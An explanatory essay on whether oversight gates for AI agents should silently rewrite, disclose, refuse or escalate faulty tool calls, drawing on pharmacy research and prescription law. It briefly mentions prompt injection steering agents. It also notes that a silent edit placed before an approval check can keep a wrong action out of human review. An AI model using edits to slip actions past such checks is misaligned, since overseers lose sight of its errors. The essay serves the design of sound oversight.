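# Should oversight layers silently rewrite an AI agent's actions or stop and ask?

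## What can a gate do when an agent proposes a wrong action?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment system. The agent uses a tool by issuing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values (arguments) to run it with. For example, a customer-support agent might refund a buyer by calling a tool named issue_refund with an order number and an amount. The operator can install a gate, which is software that checks each tool call before it runs and can allow, change or stop it.

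When a gate catches a faulty call, it can repair the call and let it run, or stop it and ask the agent or the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Pharmacists have long made the same choice about faulty prescriptions. Researchers have studied how they make it, rules govern when they may, and courts have heard cases about the consequences, so pharmacy offers a comparison for a practice that software engineers are still working out.

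Much of the engineering behind gates is meant to stop attacks. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026), for example, starts from the danger that hidden instructions in a web page will steer an agent into a call it should not make. When an agent makes an honest mistake, however, nobody is working against the correction, and the difficulty is knowing what the correct action was.

### What a gate has to go on

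In the system Shaw built and tested, the operator writes rules for each agent role. For example, a research assistant may search company filings but may request at most 100 results. For each call, the gate receives the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination and a few counts of recent calls. It returns ALLOW or DENY, and it can attach "argument rewrites", which are changes to make before the call goes out, such as removing an access key. The gate's input does not include what a customer wrote or what a shop would want.

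Some gates also receive the agent's current plan and context along with the call, as in *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *GuardianAgentBench* sorts agents' mistakes into five kinds: the wrong tool, wrong or missing values, a missing call that the task required, the same unsuitable call repeated, and calls in the wrong order. Some of these are much easier to repair than others. If an agent writes a date as mm/dd/yyyy for a tool that expects mm-dd-yyyy, a line of code can fix it. But if an agent cancels an order before checking whether the order is eligible, rewording the cancellation can't supply the missing check. Missing calls, which a gate that only edits arguments cannot fix, made up 52 to 57 per cent of the stronger models' failures in the benchmark.

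### One refund, five responses

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund an order that cost 89.00. The shop's support agent calls the refund tool with an amount of 8,900. The agent most likely gave the amount in cents, while the tool expects whole units of currency.

The gate can allow the call, and the refund of 8,900 goes out. This happens when no rule covers refund amounts, or when the limit is above 8,900. It also happens in what Shaw calls observe mode, where the gate logs its decision on each call but lets every call proceed, so operators can test a policy without interrupting work.

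With a silent edit, the gate changes 8,900 to 89.00 and lets the refund run without notifying the agent. The rule behind the edit might divide by 100 any amount that looks like cents, or it might cap every refund at what the customer paid, and here both give 89.00. If the customer had returned only one item, worth 40.00, and the agent had called the tool with 4,000, dividing would correctly give 40.00, but the cap would give 89.00. The shop would then overpay by 49.00, and neither the agent nor anyone at the shop would be told that the gate had changed the amount.

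A disclosed edit sends out the same 89.00 just as fast, and the agent gets a note with the result: "Amount changed from 8,900 to 89.00, the total paid on this order." The agent may notice if the edit was wrong, but only after the money has gone out. The note also gives the agent the right figure for its message to the customer.

If the gate refuses the call and gives a reason, no money moves. The agent reads that the refund exceeds the 89.00 paid and proposes another call. It can go back to the conversation, find that the customer returned one item, and ask for 40.00, or it can send 8,900 again. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a gate of this type. The gate withholds the blocked action and returns short written feedback, and the agent tries again from the same state. Naik and colleagues add a limit on retries. When the agent reaches it, their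 gate blocks the call for good and alerts a person, who receives the whole history, including the gate's earlier feedback.

The gate can instead ask a person. An employee of the shop sees a refund of 8,900 against an order of 89.00, and the agent waits. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes such a pause. The run stops until someone approves or rejects the call, and the developer can store the run's state and resume it later. If the employee can only approve or reject, they can't say how much the customer should get, and a rejection leaves that choice to the agent. An open question ("How much should this customer receive?") lets the employee choose the amount. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a gate trained to execute an action, ask a question it writes itself, or refuse. It is meant to ask when an action is acceptable but its intent or target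 is unclear, and to refuse when the action is unacceptable whatever the user intended.

The responses differ in who chooses the corrected action and in who learns that it needed correcting.

| Response | What happens to the refund | Who chooses the corrected amount | Who learns of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 8,900 goes out | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone reads the log |
| Silent edit | 89.00 goes out | The author of the gate's rule | Nobody, unless someone reads the log |
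| Disclosed edit | 89.00 goes out | The author of the gate's rule | The agent, afterwards |
| Refusal with a reason | Nothing goes out until the agent makes a new call | The agent | The agent, beforehand |
| Question to a person | Nothing goes out until the person answers | The person, or the agent after a plain rejection | The person, beforehand |

When the gate is a language model, it generates the corrected amount as it makes the edit, and no human has seen that amount in advance.

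Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, make the question of who chooses unusually easy to see, because they define their gate's responses formally. AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about agents, and a rule that fires can do four things. It can stop the task, ask the user to permit or halt the action, run a predefined action, or notify the agent of the broken rule and have it plan again. The predefined action is a constant, $a_p$, which the rule's author wrote down before the agent started. The agent's own correction is

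$$a_c = \Delta(u, s')$$

where $\Delta$ is the agent's planning function, $u$ is the user's instruction and $s'$ is the agent's state once it has taken in the notice. The instruction $u$ appears in the agent's correction and has no place in the constant. A rule's author can still test for facts about the instruction when deciding whether the rule should fire, but has to settle the replacement for every future user at once.

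### Modify, Pause and Escalate

Tallam (June 2026) gives the plainest recent definition of a silent edit in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a design for controlling agents inside companies. Tallam argues that a choice between allow and deny is too limited and proposes six "interruption primitives". One of them, Modify, rewrites the agent's proposed action before it takes effect and returns the new version to the agent "as if it had been the original". The rewrite is a function $r: a \mapsto a'$, and everything the agent does next builds on $a'$. For the refund, $r$ turns 8,900 into 89.00, and the agent then works from a request for 89.00 with nothing to show that it had confused cents with whole units.

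The gate hides the rewrite only from the agent. In Tallam's example, an agent fetches a quarterly report and the gate rewrites the request so that certain personal details arrive as coded tokens. The sealed audit record for that action lists the Modify and the policy clause behind it, so an auditor can find the change later.

Modify is safest in cases like that example, where the policy specifies the replacement. Personal details become tokens regardless of who is asking or why. The policy doesn't specify a replacement for a wrong refund, because the right amount depends on what the customer bought, what they returned and what the shop agreed to.

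Pause leaves the action unchanged and suspends the agent until a condition is met or a time limit runs out. The agent then resumes where it stopped. In Tallam's example, a high-impact call waits while the system rechecks the agent's authority. A shop could use Pause while its billing system confirms what the customer paid. Escalate passes the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow, and the agent waits for the reply. The reply can be any of the six primitives, so an employee could answer with a Modify that sets the refund to 40.00. The agent still wouldn't learn of the change, but someone who could check the order would have chosen the amount.

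Tallam's other primitives reduce the agent's permissions (Narrow), hold an action until a later condition is met (Defer) and undo what has already happened (Rollback). Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that the six cover every decision such a system needs. But none of the six is defined as returning a call to the agent with a reason and an invitation to try again, which is the main response in *OSGuard* and in the gates of Naik and colleagues. The list also lacks a disclosed edit. A system built strictly from this list could correct or overrule an agent but would have no standard way to explain anything to it.

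When a gate combines these responses, a silent edit can keep a wrong action from reaching human review. One of Tallam's cases is a support agent whose refunds need human approval above a threshold. If the threshold were 500, a silent edit that lowered the 8,900 refund to 89.00 before the approval check would let it through without an employee seeing it. If the approval check ran first, an employee would see the 8,900 and might wonder what else the agent has been getting wrong.

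*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can allow an action, monitor it, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny or roll back, but cannot edit the action. In the running example, an AI agent approves an insurance claim for $4,800 under a rule that sends claims of $5,000 or more to a senior reviewer. Before payment, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The gate holds the payment and routes the claim to the reviewer rather than substituting the new figure. Bhadane and colleagues reason that such software can establish whether required facts are present, where they came from and whether they agree, but not whether a decision is right in substance. This is a serious objection to editing a refund, but a much weaker one to correcting a date format, which involves no substantive decision.

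Gates that edit actions existed before language-model agents. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes how computer scientists devised "edit automata", monitors that suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, and set two conditions for them. Soundness requires that the monitored program never break the rule. Transparency requires that the monitor leave valid behaviour alone; it does not require telling anyone about a change. If the rule says that no refund may exceed the amount paid, changing an excessive refund of 8,900 to 89.00 meets both conditions, but so does changing it to 1.00, because neither condition specifies which valid action should replace a wrong one.

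### The pharmacist's version of the choice

A pharmacist who receives a faulty prescription can amend it on their own judgement or clarify it by contacting the prescriber before changing or supplying anything. In this analogy, the prescriber is the agent, the pharmacist is the gate and the patient is the principal. In *Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge* (2010), a study of one English teaching hospital, pharmacists dealt with most of the faulty orders they caught without referring to a doctor.

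A prescription for paracetamol tablets of "500 g" has one sensible reading, 500 mg, because that is a standard strength and no one makes a half-kilogram tablet. The refund of 8,900 is similarly clear if the customer returned the whole order, because the digits match the price and only the unit is wrong.

Suppose a prescription for tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, names no brand. The UK regulator's advice, *Oral tacrolimus products*, links accidental switches between products to reports of toxicity and graft rejection. It tells prescribers to name the brand, and pharmacists to contact the prescriber if the prescription is unclear. Two brands may both be sensible readings, and the prescription doesn't show which one this patient takes. The refund can be ambiguous in the same way. If the customer wrote about returning "the order" but the warehouse received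 one item worth 40.00, then 89.00 and 40.00 are both reasonable amounts. The digits in 8,900 show only that the agent meant 89.00, so a gate that restores that amount corrects the agent's arithmetic but might still pay the wrong sum.

It can be hard for someone reading an instruction to tell how many sensible readings it has. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices keeps a list of abbreviations that people misread (ISMP, 2024). Prescribers have used "M" for both thousand and million. Readers have mistaken "IU", for international units, for "IV", which means into a vein, or for the number 10. Someone who reads "IU" as "IV" thinks the order is clear, so they have no reason to call and check.

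The comparison has a large weakness. When a pharmacist calls about an error, the prescriber who made it knows the patient, can explain the intention and supply missing facts, and is accountable for the result. An agent is not accountable, and its principal may know more than it does. A gate therefore has no single response equivalent to clarifying. It can refuse and give the agent a reason, or it can ask a person who can take responsibility, but neither response reaches both the agent and that person. If pharmacists get good results from clarifying, it matters whether that is because the prescriber reconsiders or because the pharmacist consults someone who knows the case.

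The patient is also an imperfect stand-in for the principal. The patient both takes the medicine and bears the harm, whereas in the refund example the shop is the principal and the customer is an outsider who might be content with a refund of 8,900.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, what the gate should do depends on who can resolve an ambiguity. A user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. The user has a son called Bob and perhaps a new colleague with the same name. If the gate refuses the transfer and tells the agent that the recipient is ambiguous, the agent may still not know which Bob the user meant. The gate should instead ask the user, who can answer in a single word.

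## When do pharmacists change a prescription without asking, and how often are they right?

Over four weeks in 2008, doctors on the medical and elderly-care wards of an English teaching hospital entered 7,712 medication orders for patients about to go home. Pharmacists checked the orders and added 208 medicines that the doctors had left out, for a total of 7,920. *Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge* reports 664 prescribing errors, a rate of 8.4 per cent, in 630 orders. The pharmacists dealt with 524 of the 630 faulty orders (83.2 per cent) without consulting a doctor.

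Pharmacists could change a prescription without asking because the hospital's electronic prescribing system let them cancel a doctor's order and enter another, as long as they recorded a reason. The researchers searched the system for orders that pharmacists had cancelled or added. Within about a week, they met the pharmacist who had made each change and asked whether he or she had spoken to a doctor first.

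The pharmacists also compared each discharge list with the patient's inpatient chart, which doctors at the hospital still filled in on paper. When a medicine was on the chart but missing from the list, the chart gave its name and dose, so the only open question was whether the doctor had meant to stop it. Unintended omissions were the largest group of errors, at 31.0 per cent. A gate that can look up the order behind a refund is in a similar position, but one that receives only the call and a few facts about the caller, like the gate Shaw built, is much worse off.

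### Why pharmacists amended some orders and called about others

The pharmacists said they would change an order alone if they could see the patient's clinical data and had time to check it. One did most discharge orders on the ward, just after the doctors' round, so usually knew what the team was planning. Pharmacists were more likely to make a change alone if they had a good relationship with the prescriber. They also didn't want to bother doctors with trivial mistakes, such as an error in a nasal spray that the patient used only in summer, or in a medicine unrelated to the reason for admission.

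Most of the pharmacists said they would call about a wrong dose, a medicine made unsafe by the patient's other conditions, a new medicine started at discharge, or a patient with a serious illness. One said it depended on the drug. For aspirin, the blood thinner warfarin or a blood pressure medicine, the pharmacist said, "I would not just say, oh it's obvious."

A pharmacist who has read the notes is more likely to make the right change, and a mistake about a summer nasal spray does little harm. A good relationship with the doctor is a weaker reason to change a prescription without asking, because it may mean that the pharmacist knows how this doctor prescribes, or only that the doctor won't complain. An operator can give a gate access to records and can judge, for each tool, how much harm a wrong edit would do. But a gate has no equivalent of the relationship unless someone tracks how often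 its past edits to a given agent's calls were right.

The severity ratings don't fit the pharmacists' account very well. The research team and a senior pharmacist rated 131 of the 630 faulty orders minor, 481 significant and 18 serious. Even if the pharmacists corrected all the minor orders alone, at least 393 of their 524 solo changes were to orders rated significant or serious. Perhaps pharmacists on the ward used "minor" more loosely than the raters did. Or perhaps knowing the patient mattered more to them than the severity of the error, so they fixed significant errors alone when the inpatient chart made the answer plain.

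The 83.2 per cent includes changes that a pharmacist made first and reported to the doctor later. It therefore combines silent and disclosed edits, as those terms are used for gates, in unknown proportions. The distinction matters because a doctor who hears about a change the same afternoon can still object to it and might learn from it.

The researchers also did not measure how often the changes were wrong. The pharmacist who had changed the order decided, together with one of the researchers, whether it had been an error, and no doctor took part in the ratings. If a doctor deliberately stopped a medicine without writing down why, and a pharmacist put it back, the study would have recorded an error by the doctor and a correction by the pharmacist, unless the pharmacist later found out that the doctor had meant to stop it. The study may also have missed some errors, since nobody independently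 rechecked all the orders for mistakes that the pharmacists had overlooked.

The share of changes pharmacists make without asking also depends on what the software permits. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* reports interviews with pharmacists and physicians at hospitals that had replaced paper charts with electronic ordering. On paper, pharmacists had made small additions to orders, such as an extra time of day or the letters "MR" for a modified-release tablet. The electronic system allowed this only for pharmacists with the right to prescribe, so the others contacted physicians about additions they would once have made themselves. The physicians agreed that pharmacists should be able to make such amendments. A low rate of amending can therefore result solely from how the software is configured or from legal limits on what pharmacists may alter.

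In some settings, pharmacists normally call the prescriber. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, pharmacists phoned or visited the physician in most cases, and sometimes refused to dispense until the physician had corrected the prescription. Most of their interventions concerned the dose, frequency or duration of treatment. The English pharmacists also said they would call about a wrong dose, so the two groups may differ more in the errors they face than in their judgement.

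### Community pharmacists often ask the patient

High-street pharmacists don't attend ward rounds and often don't know the diagnosis. The fullest counts of their prescription changes come from the Netherlands. *Nature, frequency and determinants of prescription modifications in Dutch community pharmacies* (Buurma, de Smet and colleagues, 2001) covers 2,014 modified prescriptions from 141 pharmacies, each of which recorded its changes on one day in early 1999. The pharmacies modified 4.3 per cent of all prescriptions and 4.9 per cent of those for prescription-only medicines.

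The researchers classed 71.8 per cent of the changes to prescription-only medicines as clarifications. This meant that the prescription had a fault, typically something missing or unclear, and not that the pharmacist had contacted the prescriber. A further 22.2 per cent of the changes corrected something that could have had clinical consequences, and more than half of these were dose errors. Pharmacists therefore made about three clarifications for each potentially harmful error they corrected.

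Many of the untidy prescriptions resulted from how doctors wrote them at the time. The odds that a pharmacist would modify a prescription were 3.3 times as high if it was not printed, and 1.6 times as high if the family doctor had no computer link to the pharmacy. By 2016 electronic prescribing had become the norm. Van Loon, Borgsteede and colleagues (2021), in *Nature and frequency of prescription modifications in community pharmacies*, repeated the one-day count in 275 pharmacies. They estimated that administrative problems had fallen by about 60 per cent since 1999, while changes meant to solve or prevent a drug treatment problem had become about 30 per cent more frequent. Something similar could happen with agents. If a tool accepts dates in only one format and tells the agent so, fewer badly formatted dates will reach the gate, and a larger share of the rest will require judgement.

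The 2016 count also covers whom the pharmacist spoke to before each change. Pharmacists could name more than one person, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason for the change | Number of changes | Spoke to patient or carer | Spoke to prescriber | Spoke to none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative problem | 1,285 | 50.4% | 19.2% | 35.6% |
| Supply or reimbursement | 2,326 | 64.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
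| Possible problem with the treatment | 1,774 | 62.3% | 35.1% | 20.2% |
| All changes | 5,385 | 60.3% | 20.3% | 28.5% |

van Loon and colleagues begin their paper by remarking that pharmacists usually consult the prescriber before modifying a prescription. Their own figures put it at one change in five. Even for possible problems with the treatment, where a mistake could hurt someone, pharmacists consulted the prescriber only about a third of the time. They were more cautious with these than with other changes, though. They spoke to the prescriber more often, and were less likely to act without speaking to anyone.

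In about 45 per cent of the treatment cases, the pharmacist spoke to the patient or a carer (or, in a handful of cases, to somebody else) but not to the prescriber. This fits neither side of the contrast pharmacists normally draw between amending a prescription and clarifying it. Patients can tell the pharmacist, to take two examples from the Dutch data, that they have eight weeks' worth of tablets at home, or that they asked the doctor for more naproxen and got a prescription for tramadol. The pattern also appears in Ireland. *Prevalence and risk factors for modified prescriptions in an Irish community pharmacy* (Obasi, Tinsley and Doyle, 2015) examined 866 prescriptions at a single pharmacy, where staff had settled 51 per cent of their changes to prescription-only medicines with the patient or the patient's representative.

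A gate can do the equivalent by bypassing the agent and asking the user, as in the case of the two Bobs. This works when the user knows the missing fact. A patient knows which painkiller they asked for but probably not whether the dose is right for their kidneys. Similarly, a user who knows which Bob should get the money may not know whether a payment tool takes amounts in cents.

Pharmacists had a kind of permission for some of the changes they made without asking. Van Loon and colleagues suggest that prescribers may have been consulted so seldom because Dutch doctors and pharmacists meet regularly to agree on how to handle common situations. For example, guidelines say that a patient on fentanyl patches should also take a laxative, so when a doctor prescribes the patches alone, the pharmacist can add one. In all 97 cases in which a preventive medicine was missing, the pharmacist added it.

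Nguyen, Abadier and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription modifications by pharmacists and their views on potential prescribing authority*, surveyed 476 Dutch pharmacists, most of them in community pharmacies. 81.1 per cent said that they adjusted or started prescriptions on the basis of clinical decision rules, and 79.6 per cent that they substituted one treatment for another during shortages or to follow a local list of preferred medicines. Nearly all wanted formal authority to prescribe in at least one such situation, and 93.9 per cent said that this would require a clear division of tasks agreed with physicians. A doctor who has agreed to a rule has in effect approved the pharmacist's changes in advance for every patient the rule covers. An oversight layer's rule can carry the same approval if the principal has read it and agreed to it, but an edit that a language model makes up on the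 spot can't.

Other changes required the pharmacist to choose between possible corrections. One prescription in the 2016 data was for immediate-release tablets of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin twice a day, which is the wrong interval for that type of tablet. The doctor could have picked the wrong tablet or the wrong interval, and correcting either would have produced a valid prescription. The pharmacist switched the patient to a slow-release version twice a day. This may well have been what the doctor wanted, but it's impossible to tell from the prescription alone.

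The Dutch count understates how much pharmacists change because it excludes modifications that the researchers considered irrelevant to patient safety, including wrong pack sizes, missing signatures and impossible dosage units such as millilitres in place of milligrams. Those unit errors are similar to the "500 g" of paracetamol and the refund in cents, and they are probably the errors that pharmacists most often fix without hesitation.

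### How often the changes are right

Whenever a Dutch pharmacist consulted the prescriber before making one of these changes, the prescriber agreed to it. The study's method more or less guaranteed this result, because the researchers counted only prescriptions that pharmacists had modified. If a pharmacist called about a strange dose and the doctor said it was intentional, the unchanged prescription never entered the data.

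Expert panels provide a better test because they judge changes made by others. According to van Loon and colleagues, a panel of medical and pharmaceutical professionals assessed the error corrections from the 1999 count and judged that almost 60 per cent had improved the patient's treatment. In *Relevance of therapeutic prescription modifications in Dutch community pharmacies* (2025), another panel examined 160 changes that pharmacists had made for therapeutic reasons, and set aside 16 because there was too little information to judge them. Of the remaining 144, it rated 60 per cent relevant or highly relevant and 31.9 per cent moderately relevant, and reached no clear verdict on 7.6 per cent. In a quarter of the cases it saw a major improvement in effectiveness, safety, ease of use or efficiency.

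The 60 per cent figure is not the share of changes that were correct, because a correct change can make little difference, such as replacing half of a 10 mg tablet with one whole 5 mg tablet. The 2025 panel rated every case it reached a verdict on as at least moderately relevant, which suggests that bad changes are uncommon. But the panel judged relevance, not whether the pharmacist had chosen the best available correction. Pharmacists also reported their own changes, and the ratings don't separate changes made alone from changes made after a call. For one case in ten, experts with time to think could not tell from the record whether the change was good, though the pharmacist may have known more than the record contained. A reviewer who reads a gate's log months later will have the same difficulty if the log contains the old and new values but not the conversation behind them.

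Cases where pharmacists do ask also help estimate the risk of changing a prescription without asking. In Japan, community pharmacists contact the hospital when they have doubts about a prescription. *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* covers 184,688 hospital prescriptions sent to community pharmacies. Pharmacists contacted the hospital about 10,153 of them, roughly 5 per cent, and 384 of those contacts concerned cancer drugs taken by mouth. The prescription changed in 295 of the 384 cases, or 77 per cent, and stayed the same in the other 89.

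If those pharmacists had amended all 384 prescriptions instead of asking, up to 89 patients would have received something that the hospital, when asked, chose not to prescribe. The true number of mistakes might be lower, because some pharmacists may have asked without having a particular change in mind and some doctors may have turned down good advice. It might also be higher, because in the 295 cases where the prescription changed, the doctor may have picked a different correction from the one the pharmacist would have guessed.

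The share of queries that led to a change varied with their importance but did not rise steadily with it. All 19 queries that the researchers classed as extremely significant led to a change, as did 48 of the 62 very significant ones (77 per cent), 68 of the 113 significant ones (60 per cent) and 160 of the remaining 190 (84 per cent). Queries in the middle of the range were therefore the least likely to lead to a change. In these cases, a pharmacist could see that something important might be wrong, but the prescriber often had a reason for it.

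These figures do not apply to the orders that pharmacists amend on their own. The Japanese pharmacists asked about dangerous drugs because they had doubts, whereas the English pharmacist who restored a missing inhaler from the inpatient chart probably had very little doubt. Still, the Japanese data show that a trained professional's suspicion that a prescription is wrong can be mistaken, or at least fail to persuade the prescriber, about a quarter of the time. Software that edits everything it flags as suspicious would turn each of those false alarms into a new error.

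### When pharmacists write the orders themselves

If pharmacists make few errors when they prescribe, that is some reason to trust their amendments. In Britain, pharmacists with additional training can prescribe independently. *An investigation into prescribing errors made by independent pharmacist prescribers* compares them with doctors at one large National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust. Among 5,840 prescribed items, the error rate was 0.7 per cent for pharmacists and 9.8 per cent for doctors. Pharmacists wrote 1,026 of the items, so their rate corresponds to about seven errors.

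At a 1,000-bed teaching hospital in London, pharmacists routinely write between 75 and 80 per cent of discharge orders. In late 2013 and early 2014, trainee pharmacists checked 4,258 of these orders, written by 51 pharmacists, against the medication history, the inpatient chart and the final discharge document. They found ten errors, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and a senior pharmacist confirmed each one. Most were omitted medicines. A pharmacist who rated the errors thought one, a missing diabetes medicine, could have caused temporary harm, but a physician thought none could.

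Both results are impressive, but neither comes from a fair comparison with doctors, mainly because pharmacists and doctors may not write the same kinds of orders. A doctor admitting an acutely ill patient at night has to choose new drugs quickly and with little information, while a pharmacist preparing a discharge list mostly re-orders medicines that the patient already takes and other people have already checked.

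A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that pharmacists and doctors are equally good, and that both make errors in 0.5 per cent of routine orders and 12 per cent of difficult ones. If 2 per cent of the pharmacists' orders are difficult, their overall error rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 12\% \approx 0.7\%$$

and if 80 per cent of the doctors' orders are difficult, theirs is

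$$0.20 \times 0.5\% + 0.80 \times 12\% = 9.7\%$$

These rates are almost exactly those at the NHS trust. The example depends on a very lopsided division of labour, so case mix probably does not explain the whole gap. It could still explain a good part of it, but we cannot tell how much from the overall rates alone.

The London pharmacists had other advantages. They consulted the patient, the nurse and the physician before writing the list, and the physician later checked and signed it. The error count excluded any mistake caught before the pharmacist printed the list. Doctors at the same hospital had earlier made errors in 9 per cent of discharge orders, but they were using paper charts, and electronic prescribing began at the same time as the pharmacists' new role. The researchers considered a before-and-after comparison inappropriate.

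Measured accuracy also depends on who reviews the orders. In a pilot at a US veterans' hospital, pharmacists and physicians reviewed each other's discharge orders. An order counted as accurate if the reviewer didn't have to change its dose or frequency. Pharmacists' orders were accurate 96 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for physicians' orders. But pharmacists check prescriptions for a living, and a busy physician who skims a list will find less to correct.

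Australian hospitals have tried partnered pharmacist charting, in which a pharmacist and a doctor discuss the patient's medicines before the pharmacist writes the orders. A low error rate under this arrangement would be weak evidence for changing prescriptions without asking, because the two talk before any order is written. The arrangement is more like an AI agent agreeing on a plan with its user before making any tool calls.

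Writing an order is a different task from correcting one. A pharmacist who writes the discharge list starts with the patient, whereas one who amends an order starts with something that is probably wrong and has to work out what the doctor intended. Most oversight layers also have to infer what was intended, and they have less information than the pharmacist.

### When the prescriber makes the final decision

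At Erasmus MC, a teaching hospital in the Netherlands, software flags possible prescribing errors, and pharmacists review the alerts and advise the prescriber. In June 2021 the hospital's doctors issued or modified 145,574 prescriptions. Pharmacists had 1,914 alerts to review, and researchers analysed 417 confirmed errors among them. Staff resolved 392 of these errors (94.0 per cent) within 24 hours.

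The 94 per cent rate is high for a system built around advice, but prescribers made only about 55 per cent of the corrections themselves. Hospital pharmacists and pharmacy technicians made the rest, as local protocols allowed. The rate therefore covers both amending and clarifying, and shouldn't be treated as the success rate of asking.

Administrative errors had the lowest resolution rate, at 78.6 per cent, though they are often the errors a pharmacist could most safely fix alone. Perhaps doctors put off requests that seem unimportant, in which case referring every small slip to them would leave some uncorrected. The Erasmus researchers also compared pharmacists who specialised in the ward's patients with substitutes who normally worked elsewhere. The resolution rate was 94.4 per cent for the specialists and 91.9 per cent for the substitutes, a difference small enough to be chance. The English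 pharmacists had named knowledge of the ward as a condition for changing an order alone. Such knowledge seems to matter less when a prescriber can supply what the pharmacist doesn't know, although a resolved error is not always resolved correctly.

Advice has less effect when a prescription has no obvious error. In *Structured medication review in elderly patients with chronic kidney disease*, reviewers proposed 215 changes to patients' long-term medicines, and 114 (53.0 per cent) appeared in the patients' electronic prescriptions by the follow-up. The result depended heavily on the drug. Every proposal about anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, had a matching change. The reviewers also flagged 11 prescriptions for direct oral anticoagulants, a class of blood thinners, because the dose did not match the patient's kidney function, and none of those changed.

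The doctors may have kept the dose in those 11 prescriptions on purpose, after weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding. A reviewer with the power to amend would then have overridden 11 considered decisions. But the doctors may simply not have acted on the advice, in which case amending would have corrected 11 doses. The same uncertainty arises when a gate sends a call back to an agent and receives the same call again, since the agent may have a good reason or may have ignored the message.

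A trial involving the same class of blood thinners comes closest to a direct comparison. In *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, researchers sent electronic messages about questionable prescriptions to either the prescriber or a pharmacist. They separately analysed 139 messages about patients whose age, weight or kidney function was further from the cut-off for a different dose. The case for a change should have been clearer for these patients, but the prescription changed after only 25 per cent of messages to prescribers and 28 per cent of messages to pharmacists. With so few messages, the true difference could be anywhere from 12 percentage points in the prescribers' favour to 18 in the pharmacists'.

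The prescriber's experience made a clearer difference. Doctors who often prescribed these drugs changed 16 per cent of the prescriptions they received messages about, whereas doctors who seldom prescribed them changed 32 per cent. When the messages went to pharmacists, the rate was about the same whoever had written the prescription, between 19 and 23 per cent. The experienced doctors may have had better reasons for their doses or been more set in their habits. The trial varied who received the warning but did not test what happens when a pharmacist changes the prescription without asking.

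None of these studies directly compares amending with clarifying. A direct comparison would have pharmacists amend some errors and call about similar ones, then count the wrong medicines that reach patients in each group. Rates from different hospitals can't replace this comparison, because pharmacists choose which errors to handle alone. If the orders they amended turned out to contain fewer mistakes than the ones they called about, the most likely reason would be that they had amended the easy ones.

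## What do pharmacy rules allow a pharmacist to change without asking?

Lawmakers and professional regulators have no direct evidence on whether amending or clarifying a prescription is safer, so they have had to use judgement to decide what pharmacists may change without asking. They tend to forbid any departure from the prescription and then list exceptions. In Canada, the Government of British Columbia's *Pharmacists Regulation* (2025) prohibits pharmacists from dispensing a drug in a manner or quantity that the prescription does not authorise, with four exceptions. Pharmacists may adjust a quantity that doesn't match the available pack sizes, and may supply an equivalent product at no higher price unless the prescriber has ruled this out. They may also make changes permitted by professional bylaws or by an approved programme or protocol.

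A gate built on this pattern could edit an argument only where a written rule allowed it. How much it could edit would depend on the exceptions, which vary widely between jurisdictions.

### Correcting slips in UK prescriptions

In the UK, *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001* forbid a pharmacist to supply the more strictly controlled drugs, such as morphine, if the prescription doesn't meet the requirements for how it must be written. Since 2006, there have been exceptions for "minor typographical errors or spelling mistakes" and for one kind of omission. The total quantity must appear in both words and figures, and if the prescriber wrote only one, the pharmacist may add the other.

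A pharmacist can add "twenty-eight" beside "28" without guessing, because the same number must appear on the form in both words and figures. If the prescriber left out both, the pharmacist has nothing on the form to base a correction on, and the exception does not apply.

The pharmacist must meet four conditions before supplying the drug:

- After "all due diligence", the pharmacist has reasonable grounds to believe that the prescription is genuine.
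- The pharmacist has equally good grounds to believe that the supply matches what the prescriber intended.
- The pharmacist writes the correction on the prescription in ink or some other indelible form.
- The pharmacist marks the correction so that others can tell who made it.

*Controlled Drugs Update Prescription writing requirements for CDs*, guidance from the Scottish health board NHS Borders, suggests putting a name, date, signature and professional registration number beside each correction. The pharmacist has to contact the prescriber about faults outside the exception.

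The regulation on supply does not define "minor". A missing decimal point is a one-character slip, like a misspelt drug name, but it can multiply a dose by ten. The condition about the prescriber's intention therefore protects patients more than the word "minor" does.

The UK test lets a pharmacist correct a prescriber's writing errors, but it relies on the prescriber's decision being sound. That is reasonable for a doctor who has examined the patient, but riskier for an agent that may have misread the customer's message. A gate that applied the test to the refund would restore the 89.00 the agent intended, even if the customer was owed only 40.00 for a single returned item.

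The UK provision doesn't require the pharmacist to tell the prescriber about the correction, so it permits the equivalent of a gate's silent edit. However, the pharmacist signs the correction, and anyone who later handles the prescription can see it. A gate could similarly keep the agent's original value beside the new one, along with the rule that produced the edit and the name of the person who approved that rule.

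### Calling first about Schedule II drugs in the United States

Schedule II of the US drug laws contains medicines with a high potential for abuse, including oxycodone and fentanyl. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) leaves most details of correcting these prescriptions to the states. In *Changes Pharmacist May Make to Schedule II Paper Prescriptions*, the DEA wrote that it was drafting new regulations and that, until then, pharmacists should follow state rules or policy on what they may change after speaking to the prescriber. Washington State's Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission reports that the DEA has rescinded an older guidance document and now permits additions and changes that are consistent with state rules, after an oral consultation.

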